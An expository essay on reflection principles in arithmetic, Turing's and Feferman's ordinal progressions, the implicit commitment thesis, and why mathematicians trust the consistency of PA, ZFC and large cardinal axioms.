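A mathematician who has no particular reason to doubt PA usually believes that whatever PA proves is true. By Löb's theorem PA can't prove this about itself, yet believing it hardly feels like assuming anything new. *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer, 2022) quotes the logician Volker Halbach's remark that accepting a theory without believing that it is consistent strikes many logicians as odd, if not incoherent. But the belief that PA's theorems are true has consequences that PA doesn't prove, so it must involve some assumption that PA lacks.

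### What the belief adds

The usual argument for believing the theorems of Peano arithmetic is that its axioms are true and deduction preserves truth, so by induction on the length of proofs every theorem is true.

To write this argument out, we have to add the word "true" to the language of PA, along with Tarski's axioms for it. These axioms alone don't let us prove any new arithmetical sentence. The new strength comes from applying induction to the property "every proof of length n has a true conclusion". PA has induction axioms only for properties its own language can express, and this isn't one of them. Most mathematicians extend induction to such properties without noticing, because they accept it for any definite property of numbers, whatever language expresses it.

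Reflection for Peano arithmetic (PA) implies Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent. Uniform reflection is stronger, because it allows the step from "PA proves each case" to "every case holds". In 1968 Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy proved that adding uniform reflection to PA yields exactly the same theorems as adding induction up to an infinite ordinal called ε₀ ("epsilon-nought").

Ordinals continue the count after 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first infinite one is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and, much later, ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. *Human and Machine Logic* (Good, 2003), a 1967 reply to Lucas, pictures them as gods: Zeus-ω made all the Zeuses with finite numbers, and Zeus-(ω + 1) made Zeus-ω. The ordinal ε₀ is the first ordinal after all the towers ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Counting down from any ordinal ends after finitely many steps, so induction works for ordinals too. If a property holds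 of an ordinal whenever it holds of all smaller ones, it holds of every ordinal.

PA can express statements about the ordinals below ε₀ by using whole numbers as names for them. It proves induction up to each finite tower of ω's, but taller towers need longer proofs, and no single proof in PA covers them all. PA can, however, describe how to write the proof for a tower of height n, so it proves that for every n, PA proves induction up to that tower. Adding uniform reflection to PA lets us conclude that induction holds up to every tower, and so up to ε₀. Gentzen's consistency proof for PA also uses induction up to ε₀.

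### Repeating the step

PA with its reflection principle is a new system that can't prove its own reflection principle, so a mathematician who trusts it can take the same step again. In 1939 Turing studied what happens when this continues into the infinite. Write F[α] for the system at stage α:

- F[0] is PA.
- F[α + 1] is F[α] plus the reflection principle for F[α], or just Con(F[α]).
- At an ordinal with no immediate predecessor, such as ω, the system combines everything from the earlier stages.

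Turing called such a series an ordinal logic, and he hoped to use it to overcome the incompleteness that Gödel had found. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinal logics* (1998) defines an ordinal logic more generally, as any uniform mechanical way of assigning a formal system to each representation of an ordinal that a program can use.

Turing proved that for every true Π1 sentence there is a system at stage ω + 1 that proves it. So if Goldbach's conjecture is true, some system only one step past the first infinite ordinal proves it, which is surprisingly early. This is consistent with Gödel's result that no consistent formal system proves every true Π1 sentence, because a program can represent ω + 1 in many ways, and different representations give different systems. Which representation works depends on the sentence, and no single one works for all of them.

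Turing also hoped to reach every truth of the form "for every x there is a y such that…", where a machine can check the rest. The statement that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two has this form, since it means that every number has such a pair above it. Feferman proved in 1962 that Turing's series can't reach all truths of this form, even with the full local reflection principle, □P → P for every P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* gives a short proof. Let T be PA together with all the true Π1 sentences, and suppose that everything in F[α] follows from T. If F[α] proves P, then P follows from T, and so does □P → P. If F[α] doesn't prove P, then ¬□P is a true Π1 sentence, and □P → P again follows from T. The series therefore never gets beyond T, and T can't prove some of the truths Turing wanted.

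In contrast, Feferman proved that under uniform reflection every true sentence of arithmetic, however complicated, is a theorem of some system in the series, at a stage below ω^(ω^(ω + 1)). Logicians call this Feferman's completeness theorem.

Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, found much simpler proofs and the exact number of steps. They classify sentences by how often "for every" and "there is" alternate at the front. A Πₖ sentence starts with "for every" and has k alternating blocks, so the statement about pairs of primes is Π₂. For each n, a series of length ω^n + 1 is enough to prove any true Π₂ₙ₊₁ sentence. This can't be improved in general, because there is a true sentence with 2n blocks that no series of length ω^n or less can prove. All these lengths are below ω^ω.

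For Π1 sentences, n is 0 and two steps are enough. Pakhomov and colleagues need fewer steps than Turing because they allow any ordering that a program can compute and PA can prove is an ordering. With the stricter system of names that logicians normally use, their upper bound is ω^(n + 1) + 1, which gives Turing's ω + 1 for Π1 sentences.

### How the notation hides the answer

Two steps of reflection, or even ω + 1, can't teach anyone that Goldbach's conjecture is true, because Turing's proof encodes the conjecture in the notation for the ordinal.

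In the usual notation, the name of an ordinal with no immediate predecessor contains a program that lists the names of smaller ordinals in increasing order. To name ω, we could use a program that lists the names of 0, 1, 2 and so on. Consider a program e that, on input n, tests Goldbach's conjecture for even numbers up to n. It outputs the name of n if it finds no counterexample, and the name of λ + 1 if it finds one, where λ is whatever ordinal e itself is supposed to name. A relative of the diagonal lemma lets a program refer to its own code in this way.

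1. F[λ] combines all the systems whose names e lists.
2. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, e eventually lists λ + 1, so F[λ] contains F[λ + 1].
3. One of the axioms of F[λ + 1] is Con(F[λ]). So if the conjecture is false, F[λ] proves its own consistency, and is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem.
4. So if F[λ] is consistent, Goldbach's conjecture is true. PA can prove this conditional.
5. F[λ + 1] contains PA and has Con(F[λ]) as an axiom, so it proves Goldbach's conjecture.

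None of these lines assumes that the conjecture is true. If it is false, F[λ + 1] is inconsistent and proves everything, including the conjecture. If it is true, e lists 0, 1, 2 and so on for ever, λ is ω, and F[λ + 1] is a sound system at stage ω + 1. We can't tell which case we are in without knowing whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, so the proof in F[λ + 1] can't help us find out.

The infinitely many consistency statements below stage ω are not needed for this result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that we could get the same result from a perverse description of PA's axioms. Under this description, a sentence is an axiom if it is an axiom of PA, or if it is "0 = 1" and Goldbach's conjecture has a counterexample. If the conjecture is true, this describes exactly the axioms of PA. The statement that this system is consistent immediately implies the conjecture, but only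 someone who already knows that the conjecture is true can recognise the system as PA.

Feferman's theorem has the same weakness. For any arithmetical sentence P, a program can generate all the finite attempts to build a refutation of P and arrange them in an order that has an infinite descending sequence exactly when P is false. Pakhomov and colleagues use Löb's theorem to show that by repeating uniform reflection along this order, and then once more, we can prove that induction works along it, and P follows. But the order is a genuine ordinal only if P is true, so recognising it as one is at least as hard as recognising that P is true.

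We might try to avoid such tricks by fixing one name for each ordinal in advance. Feferman showed that some choices of names lead to every truth of arithmetic. But according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), none of these choices can be defined even by a Σ¹₁ formula, a fairly broad kind of definition in which we can say that there is a set of numbers with a given arithmetical property.

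Repeating reflection can still be informative. According to the mailing-list post *Progressions of theories*, a series of reflections formalises part of our knowledge if we know that its label names an ordinal. We do know this when we use a natural system of names, such as the usual one for ordinals below ε₀. Pakhomov and colleagues point out that with natural names, the number of steps needed to obtain a theory is also a good measure of the theory's strength.

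### Can a mind go on outdoing machines for ever?

These results bear on Lucas's claim that a mind can outdo any machine by asserting its Gödel sentence. Good accepted that a person can do this for each machine but called the victory hollow, because a second computer programmed with Gödel's construction could do it too. A program could also add one Gödel sentence after another, combine the resulting systems into one at stage ω and repeat the process from there. Good concluded that anyone arguing that minds surpass machines should rely on counting through the ordinals instead of on Gödel's theorem. He expected a good enough program to count through them as far as any person could.

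Lucas (2003) replied that a contest of one-upmanship would end in a draw, but that he was asking only whether a named machine matches a given person. A second machine's success doesn't show that the first machine matches that person.

The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter later raised the related difficulty that a mind might at some point fail to think of a new method of naming ordinals. New methods are always eventually needed because, by a theorem of Church and Kleene, no program can name all the ordinals that programs can represent. Lucas left it to the mechanist to invent names for ordinals such as ω, and repeated that the mind only has to move on to the next ordinal, "which is always an easy, unproblematic step". He also noted that Turing thought it took intuition to recognise that a formula represents an ordinal.

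Turing's trick shows that the next step is not always easy. Suppose the mechanist presents F[λ] from the argument above as a model of Lucas. Its Gödel sentence is equivalent to Con(F[λ]), which implies Goldbach's conjecture, so Lucas can justifiably assert the Gödel sentence only if he has good reason to believe the conjecture. Koellner's example of PA + RH raised the same difficulty, but the only axioms F[λ] adds to PA are consistency statements.

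Feferman's completeness theorem implies that a mind that could recognise every name of an ordinal could eventually prove every truth of arithmetic. This does not support Lucas, because the set of such names is even more complicated than the set of arithmetical truths. Anyone who credits people with this ability has already assumed that they are not machines. Lewis made a similar objection in *Lucas Against Mechanism*, which notes that what it calls Lucas arithmetic belongs to the family of systems that Turing and Feferman studied, and that some of its proofs are infinitely long, so nobody could write them out and check them. Feferman agreed with Penrose that repeating Gödel's construction gives no mechanical procedure for establishing Π1 truths. It gives people no procedure for this either, unless they have some other way of recognising ordinals.

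### How far acceptance reaches

Feferman wanted to find out how much a mathematician who accepts a given theory ought to accept on reflection. Following Kreisel, he allowed the mathematician to extend the series to stage α only after a system at an earlier stage has proved that the name of α represents an ordinal. This rules out Turing's trick, since nobody could show that e names an ordinal without first proving Goldbach's conjecture.

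Feferman applied this idea to people who accept the whole numbers as a completed totality, but accept a set of numbers only if they can define it from what they already have. He and Kurt Schütte independently calculated in the 1960s that such people can reach every ordinal below Γ₀ ("gamma-nought"), which is far larger than ε₀. Someone who recognises that the whole process is sound can go past Γ₀, but that recognition is not a step in the process.

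*Reflecting and unfolding* (Cantini 2021) traces Feferman's later attempts to answer the same question. In 1991 Feferman used a theory in which "true" can apply to sentences that contain the word "true", which made the long series of systems unnecessary. In 2000 he and Thomas Strahm instead asked which operations and principles are already implicit in a theory's concepts, and called the result the theory's "unfolding".

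### Does accepting a theory commit anyone to more?

Feferman's project assumes the implicit commitment thesis. In the philosopher Walter Dean's wording, anyone who accepts the axioms of a theory is also committed to accepting further statements in the same language that the axioms don't settle. For PA, the further statements are usually its reflection principles. The thesis needs some restriction, because the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication settles every statement in its language.

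Brauer thinks the argument from truth is a poor defence of the thesis. Someone who accepts PA together with a strong enough theory of truth can prove the reflection principle, so their commitment to it is explicit. That leaves open why they should accept the theory of truth. Brauer argues instead from mathematical certainty, which means having no mathematical grounds for doubt. If P follows from some axioms, any ground for doubting P is a ground for doubting at least one of the axioms. Suppose you are certain of a theory's axioms but doubt the claim that if the theory proves P, then P is true. You must then think it possible that P follows from the axioms and is still false. But that could happen only if one of the axioms were false, and you have no doubts about those.

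Brauer requires the person to have a fixed description of the axioms, and to recognise that they accept everything that fits it. This excludes perverse descriptions such as the one that adds "0 = 1" if Goldbach's conjecture is false. But the argument also assumes that "provable" refers to ordinary finite proofs. The axioms of PA can't guarantee this, because they also hold in nonstandard models. To rule these models out, a person has to rely on their understanding of "finite", which goes beyond accepting the axioms.

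Dean objects that a person may have reasons for accepting a theory that support nothing stronger. Brauer discusses both of Dean's examples. One is the finitist, who accepts only reasoning about particular, concretely given numbers and calculations. The philosopher William Tait argued that this kind of reasoning yields exactly primitive recursive arithmetic, a system weaker than PA. The finitist can accept each of its rules of calculation separately, but has no concept of the infinite collection of them, and so can't state that they are all reliable. Brauer agrees, but doesn't think this refutes the thesis, because the finitist has no description of the theory by which they could recognise it as one they accept.

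The other example comes from Daniel Isaacson, who held that the theorems of PA are exactly the truths we can recognise just by understanding what the whole numbers are. Con(PA) is also a truth about numbers, but to recognise it we need concepts from outside arithmetic, such as proof or infinite set. If someone accepts PA only because they understand what the whole numbers are, that understanding gives them no reason to accept Con(PA). Brauer concedes that this refutes the most general form of the thesis, and defends a slightly weaker one.

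A person in either position can withhold judgment on the reflection principle without contradicting themselves. Denying it would be much harder to defend. Someone who accepted PA and also ¬Con(PA) would believe that their own axioms are inconsistent, just as the system S proves its own inconsistency.

In 2019 Nicolai and Piazza proposed a compromise. On their view, everyone who accepts a theory has to accept a fixed "semantic core", which includes the principle that the theory's axioms are true. Whether they also have to accept a reflection principle depends on their reasons for accepting the theory. The finitist and Isaacson's mathematician can accept only the core, while someone who thinks that PA describes a definite structure of numbers also has to accept a reflection principle. This explains better than the general thesis why reasonable people disagree about what follows from accepting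 PA.

Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, look for principles that would apply to everyone. They use two:

- **Invariance.** Suppose a very weak theory of arithmetic can verify that a fast procedure converts every proof in F into a proof in F′. Then accepting F′ brings all the commitments of accepting F.
- **Reflection.** Suppose the weak theory can prove that P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on are all axioms of F. Then accepting F commits you to "for every n, P(n)".

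Together these imply that accepting F commits you to its uniform reflection principle. For each property P and each pair of numbers y and n, F proves the sentence "if y codes a proof in F of P(n), then P(n)", just as it proves each case of t:P → P in Artemov's Logic of Proofs. Let F′ be F with all these sentences added as axioms. Each proof in F′ converts quickly into one in F, so by Invariance, accepting F commits you to everything that accepting F′ does. By Reflection, this includes "for every y and n, if y codes a proof in F of P(n), then P(n)", which is uniform reflection for P.

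Łełyk and Nicolai show that for systems such as PA, either principle is harmless without the other, so Dean's finitist can avoid the conclusion by rejecting one of them. The finitist might deny that accepting each case of a general statement separately is the same as accepting the statement itself. The finitist might also reject Invariance, since two lists of axioms can have the same theorems without being equally evident.

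Set theory is less straightforward, because the second principle requires names for the things a theory is about, and the language of ZFC has no names for sets. If we add names for the whole numbers, the same reasoning leads from ZFC to Con(ZFC), but with a name for every set, the second principle adds nothing and we get no commitments beyond ZFC. Łełyk and Nicolai therefore prefer to compare theories in different languages by translating between them.

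### Inference, entitlement or trust

Even if accepting PA commits a mathematician to its soundness, we can still ask what justifies them in believing that PA is sound. Zicchetti (2023), in *Soundness arguments and transmission*, compares the argument from the truth of PA's axioms to its soundness with arguments about the reliability of perception. According to liberals, you can be justified in believing the axioms as long as you have no reason to doubt that PA is sound, so the argument can give you a new justification for believing that it is. According to conservatives, you need a justification for believing that PA is sound before you can be justified in relying on PA, so nobody can acquire that justification from the argument, even though it is valid.

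The philosopher Cezary Cieśliński has tried to justify the step without using the concept of truth. He is a deflationist, so he thinks sentences such as "'P' is true if and only if P" give the full meaning of "true". As *Reflecting on believability* explains, this is a problem because these sentences alone don't prove that everything PA proves is true. Cieśliński instead reasons about which sentences are believable. All the theorems of PA are, and if we can show that every case of a general statement is believable, then so is the general statement. PA proves each sentence of the form "if y codes a proof of P(n), then P(n)", so each is believable, and so is uniform reflection. The last step, from "this is believable" to believing it, is a rule about what a reasonable person with no grounds for doubt should believe, rather than a deduction.

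Leon Horsten argues in *On reflection* (2021) that someone who reflects on their acceptance of PA can acquire a warranted belief in its consistency without having a justification for that belief. He connects this with Crispin Wright's idea of entitlement. Every investigation takes some things for granted, and Wright holds that we may rely on them without evidence, provided we have no reason to think they are false. A mathematician who uses PA already relies on its consistency in this sense, and on reflection comes to believe it explicitly.

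Cieśliński and Horsten both make the step depend on the absence of doubt, so neither account helps someone who suspects that PA is inconsistent and who would need independent evidence. For someone without such doubts, the step can be reasonable even though it is not a deduction from PA. In taking it, they make explicit the trust they showed by relying on the axioms.

The same question comes up again after each step. Łełyk and Nicolai obtain every series of uniform reflections shorter than ω² by applying their two principles repeatedly, and they conjecture that the method extends at least to ω^ω. Whatever the length, a program can list all the statements the mathematician has accepted by that point, so those statements form another formal system. If that system is consistent, it doesn't prove its own reflection principle.

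The mathematician also can't complete the process by announcing that they accept everything it will ever lead to. If a program can list those results, the announcement is itself a reflection principle for the whole list, and it belongs to a stronger system whose soundness they haven't yet asserted. If no program can list them, the mathematician has no general method for recognising which statements they have accepted.

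## Why mathematicians believe that arithmetic and set theory are consistent

A mathematician who suspects that PA is inconsistent needs a reason to trust it beyond reflection on what they already accept. Logicians have proved in several ways, from different assumptions, that PA is consistent, so how much each proof helps a doubter depends on what the doubter will assume.

### The whole numbers satisfy the axioms

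The simplest proof that PA is consistent is that its axioms are true of the whole numbers and deduction preserves truth. Chow (2018) points out in *The Consistency of Arithmetic* that mathematicians normally show axioms to be consistent this way, by exhibiting a structure that satisfies them. By that standard, the consistency of PA is an ordinary theorem, easily proved in ZFC and in much weaker systems.

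The proof assumes that there is an endless sequence 0, 1, 2 and so on. Anyone who asks whether PA is consistent already accepts something similar, because PA's formulas and proofs can have any finite length. The proof also assumes that every formula of arithmetic expresses a definite property, however many times "for every" and "there is" alternate in it. No program can decide in general which numbers have such a property. If someone proved both P and ¬P, we might have no way to calculate which was false. A doubter could suspect that P has no definite meaning and that PA's induction axioms for such properties aren't true.

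According to *The Price of Mathematical Scepticism* (2021), people who accept the idea of an arbitrary natural number can conclude that every arithmetical sentence is true or false and that PA is consistent. Finitists can't use this argument, but it doesn't require belief in a separate realm of abstract objects. Chow notes that Feferman rejected that belief and was still completely convinced that the natural numbers satisfy PA's axioms.

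The argument doesn't assume Con(PA), so it isn't circular in the usual sense. But it extends induction to statements about truth, and someone who doubts induction will doubt that step at least as much as PA itself. *Classical Logic without Bivalance* (2025) gives a consistency proof that avoids the usual appeal to a model, but it also relies on ordinary induction and doesn't claim to start from anything more secure than PA.

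### Gentzen's proof

In 1936 Gentzen replaced the assumption about truth with one about ordinals. In its best-known form, his proof starts from a supposed proof of 0 = 1 in PA. A mechanical procedure turns this into another proof of 0 = 1. Gentzen assigns each proof an ordinal below ε₀ so that the new proof always has a smaller ordinal. Repeating the procedure would give an endless series of ever smaller ordinals. No such series exists, so PA has no proof of 0 = 1.

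These ordinals can be defined without infinite sets. Chow writes them as nested lists, with `[]` for 0, `[[]]` for 1, `[[],[]]` for 2 and `[[[]]]` for ω, and a program can tell which of two lists is larger. Gentzen's proof needs only the claim that no program can print smaller and smaller lists forever.

The ordinals below ω² illustrate why this is plausible. They have the form ω·a + b for whole numbers a and b. At each step down, either b decreases, or a decreases and b can become any whole number. But b can decrease only finitely many times before a has to, and a can decrease only finitely many times, so the sequence ends. Similar reasoning works for ω³, ω^ω and each taller tower, but Gentzen's proof needs the result for all the towers at once, which goes beyond PA.

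The rest of the proof needs only primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), the weak system that Tait identified with finitist reasoning. PRA with the claim about ordinals is neither stronger nor weaker than PA. It proves Con(PA), but it lacks PA's induction for complicated properties and can't prove everything that PA proves. So a proof of Con(PA) doesn't have to assume more than PA does, although people often say it must. If PA were inconsistent, we could apply Gentzen's procedure to a proof of a contradiction and get a program that printed smaller and smaller lists for ever.

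Mathematicians differ over how much certainty this adds. *From Boolean Valued Analysis to Quantum Set Theory* (2021) quotes the view of Bourbaki, a group of French mathematicians, that it is "essentially a matter of personal psychology for each mathematician".

### Gödel's translation

Some doubts about PA concern the law that every statement is either true or false. Heyting arithmetic has the same axioms as PA, but its logic omits this law. In 1933 Gödel showed that dropping the law doesn't make arithmetic any safer from contradiction, and Gentzen independently proved the same result.

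The proof translates "A or B" as "not both not-A and not-B", and "some number has property A" as "not every number lacks property A". This turns every theorem of PA into a theorem of Heyting arithmetic and leaves 0 = 1 unchanged, so a contradiction in PA would give a contradiction in Heyting arithmetic. The conversion is mechanical and requires almost no assumptions. So even if some arithmetical statements are neither true nor false, that alone gives no reason to expect a contradiction in PA. But the translation doesn't help anyone who doubts induction, because Heyting arithmetic has the same induction axioms as PA.

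### Artemov's selector proofs

The proofs so far all use some principle that PA lacks. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues that we can prove PA consistent by PA's own means. He thinks Con(PA) is too strong because it is a single sentence about all numbers, which in a nonstandard model include infinite ones that can't code any real proof. He instead states consistency as a scheme with one sentence for each ordinary number n: "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1."

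If PA is consistent, it proves each of these sentences by a calculation. Artemov wants more than this, namely a single program that outputs a PA proof of the nth sentence for any n, along with a proof in PA that the program always succeeds. He calls this a selector proof. Given a number d that codes a proof in PA, his program uses the following argument:

1. Find a limit on how complicated the formulas in the proof are.
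2. Define truth for formulas up to that limit. PA can do this for each limit, although by Tarski's theorem it can't define truth for all of arithmetic.
3. Show, by induction along the proof, that every line is true by this definition.
4. Since 0 = 1 is not true by this definition, d does not code a proof of 0 = 1.

This is the argument from the truth of the axioms, with a separate definition of truth for each proof.

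Artemov's critics mostly accept the mathematics but dispute its significance. In *Forward*, a message to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, Chow (2019) pointed out that logicians had long known similar results about parts of PA and of set theory. The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck showed that a weak theory can prove that even an inconsistent system, such as PA + 0 = 1, proves every sentence in its own scheme, simply because an inconsistent system proves everything. In *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, Artemov (2019) replied that his proposal also requires an ordinary mathematical argument explaining why each particular proof can't end in 0 = 1, which rules out Heck's example.

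Anton Freund objected that the scheme, unlike Con(PA), doesn't let us infer that PA's Π1 theorems are true, and that this inference was the main purpose of the consistency proofs Hilbert wanted. Artemov answered in *Provability of Consistency* (2019) that Hilbert had asked only whether real proofs could lead to a contradiction.

Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, shows that the result offers little reassurance to someone who doubts PA's consistency, though Gadsby takes no side in the dispute. For any mechanically checkable property, PA has a selector proof that every number has it exactly when PA proves "if Con(PA), then every number has it". If the property is "does not code a proof of 0 = 1", the conditional is "if Con(PA), then Con(PA)", which is trivial. We still need uniform reflection to get from the selector proof to Con(PA), so we still have to trust PA. Grobner (2026),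 in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, extends selector proofs to set theory and agrees that they don't challenge Gödel's theorem.

Artemov also thinks selector proofs refute the arguments of Lucas and Penrose. But a consistent machine still can't prove its own Gödel sentence, which is what Lucas asks it to do.

### No contradiction so far

Mathematicians have worked with PA for about a century without finding a contradiction. How strongly this supports PA's consistency depends on how likely they were to find a contradiction if one existed. The shortest proof of a contradiction might be too long for anyone to write down, and mathematicians mostly prove theorems that interest them, not theorems that would test the axioms.

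The record is stronger evidence of consistency than a failed search for a contradiction would be, because every Π1 theorem predicts the results of calculations. For example, the proof that √2 is irrational predicts that no computer will ever find positive whole numbers a and b with a² = 2b². Chow imagines a strict formalist, Stefan, who thinks mathematical symbols have no meaning. Stefan can observe that such predictions keep coming true but can't explain why. We should expect them to come true if the axioms of PA are true. However, an inconsistent system could do as well until somebody found the contradiction.

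History provides some evidence about how long it takes to find a contradiction in an inconsistent system. Bertrand Russell found the one in Frege's *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* nine years after the first volume appeared. A system that Church published in 1932 lasted three years, and one that W. V. Quine published in 1940 lasted two. All three contradictions were short. This evidence is limited because we know only about the contradictions that people have found.

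Someone who finds talk of all possible proofs meaningless might still want to know that PA has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than, say, a trillion symbols. PA can prove such statements fairly briefly, but someone who doubts PA would want a proof in a weaker system. According to Chow, the logician Pavel Pudlák and others conjecture that these weaker-system proofs become enormously long. If they are right, any such proof short enough to read would rule out only contradictions much shorter than itself.

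### Nelson and Voevodsky

The Princeton mathematician Edward Nelson doubted induction. The usual justification is that we can reach every number by repeatedly adding 1 to 0. Nelson thought this assumes a completed collection of all numbers. A tower of powers such as 2^(2^(2^…)) is supposed to define a number that we could reach by counting, but for a tall enough tower, we can express the number of steps only with another such tower. *The Inconsistency of Arithmetic* (Baez, 2011) quotes Nelson's complaint that this "counts chickens before they are hatched".

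On 26 September 2011, *inconsistency of P* (Nelson 2011) announced a proof that PA, and even a small part of PRA, is inconsistent. The proof used the complexity of a number, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Gregory Chaitin proved that every consistent theory has a limit ℓ such that the theory never proves that any particular number has complexity above ℓ. If it did, a program shorter than ℓ could search the theory's proofs for such a number and print it, so the number's complexity would be below ℓ.

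The mathematician Terence Tao found the error from an outline of Nelson's argument and explained it in comments on Baez's post. Nelson couldn't assume that his whole theory was consistent, so he worked with proofs of limited complexity. A program that searches only those proofs has to specify the limits, and the argument uses so many different limits that some of these programs are longer than ℓ. A program that searches all proofs is short enough, but it may find a proof that exceeds the limits, and Nelson would then have to assume that the whole theory is consistent to get a contradiction.

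Nelson disagreed at first, but withdrew the claim on 1 October. He also credited Daniel Tausk, who had found the error independently, and added that the consistency of PA "remains an open problem".

A year earlier, the Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky had also suggested that PA might be inconsistent. In *What if Current Foundations of Mathematics are Inconsistent?*, a public lecture at the Institute for Advanced Study in September 2010, he questioned the standard proofs of Con(PA). He objected that Gentzen had only declared the claim about ordinals to be self-evident. Chow replies that Gentzen argued for it, and that mathematicians accept much stronger uses of induction elsewhere.

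*But WHAT is an open problem in mathematics?* (2011), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, reports Voevodsky's later explanation that the inconsistency of PA is an open problem, whereas its consistency is not an interesting one because Gödel showed that nobody can prove it. This overstates Gödel's theorem, which rules out a proof only within PA. In a comment on the post, Chow suggested a more charitable reading, in which Voevodsky was treating PA the way other mathematicians treat measurable cardinals, which are extremely large infinite sets. They don't expect a generally accepted proof that these are consistent, but someone might find a contradiction.

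Doubts about PA's consistency extend to other parts of mathematics. According to Chow, the logician Harvey Friedman announced in 2015 that if PA is inconsistent, then so is a very weak theory combined with the standard principle of analysis that every bounded infinite sequence of fractions contains a subsequence whose terms get arbitrarily close together.

Voevodsky also wanted to know how mathematics could continue after an inconsistency was found. *Voevodsky and inconsistent systems* (Franklin, 2011) describes the lecture's main proposal as a way to get correct theorems from inconsistent systems. Chow thinks mathematicians would probably find the cause of the contradiction and switch to a system that avoided it. For many theorems, they already know which axioms the proofs need.

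### Sets built in stages

Nobody has found a consistency proof for ZFC like Gentzen's for arithmetic. According to *From Boolean Valued Analysis to Quantum Set Theory*, Gaisi Takeuti's conjecture and its solution gave a proof of this type for the theory of the real numbers, and Toshiyasu Arai gave one for a substantial part of ZFC. Mathematicians believe ZFC is consistent mainly because they have a picture of what its axioms describe.

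In the iterative conception, sets appear in stages, starting from nothing. Each stage contains every set whose members all appeared at earlier stages, and the stages continue through the infinite ordinals. This explains what went wrong in Russell's paradox, which concerns the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. In this picture no set is a member of itself, so Russell's set would have to contain every set. But new sets appear at every stage, so no stage comes after all of them, and Russell's set never appears.

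If this picture of sets is coherent and ZFC describes it correctly, ZFC is consistent. But this argument assumes much more than the corresponding one for PA. *The Price of Mathematical Scepticism* describes the first few steps beyond PA. We can justify believing that second-order arithmetic is consistent by accepting arbitrary infinite sequences of numbers as well as arbitrary numbers. For third-order arithmetic, we can also accept arbitrary functions. ZFC goes much further, since it lets us take all subsets of an infinite set, then all subsets of the result, and so on through infinitely many stages.

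The American philosopher George Boolos argued in 1971 that the picture doesn't justify all the axioms. The axiom of replacement states that if we replace each member of a set with some other set, the results also form a set. It guarantees that there are very many stages, but the idea of building sets in stages doesn't determine how far the stages go. In a later essay, Boolos doubted that there are as many objects as ZFC implies. Someone can doubt that these sets exist without expecting a contradiction, but the doubt removes the picture's support for the strongest parts of ZFC.

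No one has found a contradiction in ZFC since the 1920s, which is also evidence that it is consistent. But most mathematics outside set theory uses only a small part of ZFC's strength, so ordinary work tests the weaker axioms much more thoroughly than replacement. Feferman argued that nearly all the mathematics used in science needs systems no stronger than PA. If he is right, the success of science is evidence for PA's consistency but only weak evidence for ZFC's.

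### A machine that should never stop

ZFC is consistent if and only if a certain fairly small Turing machine never stops. The machine goes through all possible proofs in ZFC and stops if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. Its program is a table with one row for each state. For each symbol the machine might read, the row specifies what to write, which way to move and which state comes next.

In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson published a 7,910-state Turing machine whose behaviour ZFC can't settle if ZFC is consistent. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists later improvements. The record was 432 states until October 2026, when several people, some of them working with AI systems, reduced it to 215. Vladimir Reshetnikov's 215-state machine dates from 21 October and was still the record in early November. It searches for contradictions in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, but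 Gödel proved that adding this axiom can't introduce a contradiction.

The 215-state machine reads only two symbols, so its program has 430 instructions. Believing that ZFC is consistent means predicting that this machine will never stop. Running the machine for long enough would show if the prediction is wrong, although this might take longer than the age of the universe. No amount of running could confirm that the machine never stops, and if it never does, proving this requires an assumption that ZFC lacks.

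The size of such a machine doesn't measure how risky the prediction is. Matthew House started from the 432-state machine for ZF and built a 493-state machine for ZFC with an axiom about subtle cardinals, which are far larger than any sets that ZFC can prove to exist. The prediction about the larger machine is much riskier, although that machine has only 61 more states.

### Large cardinals

Large cardinal axioms assert that very large infinite sets exist. One of the weakest asserts that there is an inaccessible cardinal, a size too large to reach from smaller sizes by the methods ZFC provides. The sets formed at stages below an inaccessible cardinal together satisfy every axiom of ZFC, so ZFC with this axiom proves Con(ZFC). But anyone who doubts that ZFC is consistent will doubt the consistency of the stronger theory even more.

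Logicians rank theories by consistency strength. One theory is at least as strong as another if its consistency implies the other's. PA is below ZFC, which is below ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal, and ZFC with a measurable cardinal is much higher. Logicians can construct artificial theories whose strengths can't be compared, but nearly all the axioms that mathematicians have proposed for other reasons can be ranked in a single order. Some set theorists take this as a sign that the axioms are not arbitrary. The ranking doesn't show that any of the theories are consistent, though, because a contradiction in one would make every stronger theory inconsistent too.

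Gödel suggested in 1947 that we might also accept an axiom because of its consequences. In the 1980s Donald Martin, John Steel and Hugh Woodin showed that axioms asserting the existence of certain large cardinals settle questions about sets of real numbers that ZFC leaves open. For example, these axioms imply that every set of real numbers we can define using "for every real number" and "there is a real number" has a well-defined length. Many set theorists find these answers natural and count them in favour of the axioms. Feferman was not persuaded, because he doubted that such questions about arbitrary sets of real numbers have definite answers. Attractive consequences are also weak evidence of consistency, because an inconsistent theory implies every statement, including the attractive ones.

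Confidence falls as the axioms get stronger. After Nelson's announcement, a commenter in the forum thread *Edward Nelson claims proof of inconsistency in Peano Arithmetic* put the probability that PA is consistent at about 99.5 per cent, and gave ZF about 99 per cent. These figures are guesses, but most mathematicians would also be more confident in PA than in ZF. PA has several consistency proofs with different assumptions, so someone who rejects one may accept another. Confidence in ZFC depends mainly on the picture of sets as formed in stages and on the long record of work in which no contradiction has been found. Large cardinal axioms extend that picture beyond what ZFC requires, and fewer people have tested them.

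In the late 1960s Reinhardt, who later worked on epistemic arithmetic, proposed a large cardinal axiom stronger than all the usual ones. Kenneth Kunen proved in 1971 that it contradicts ZFC.

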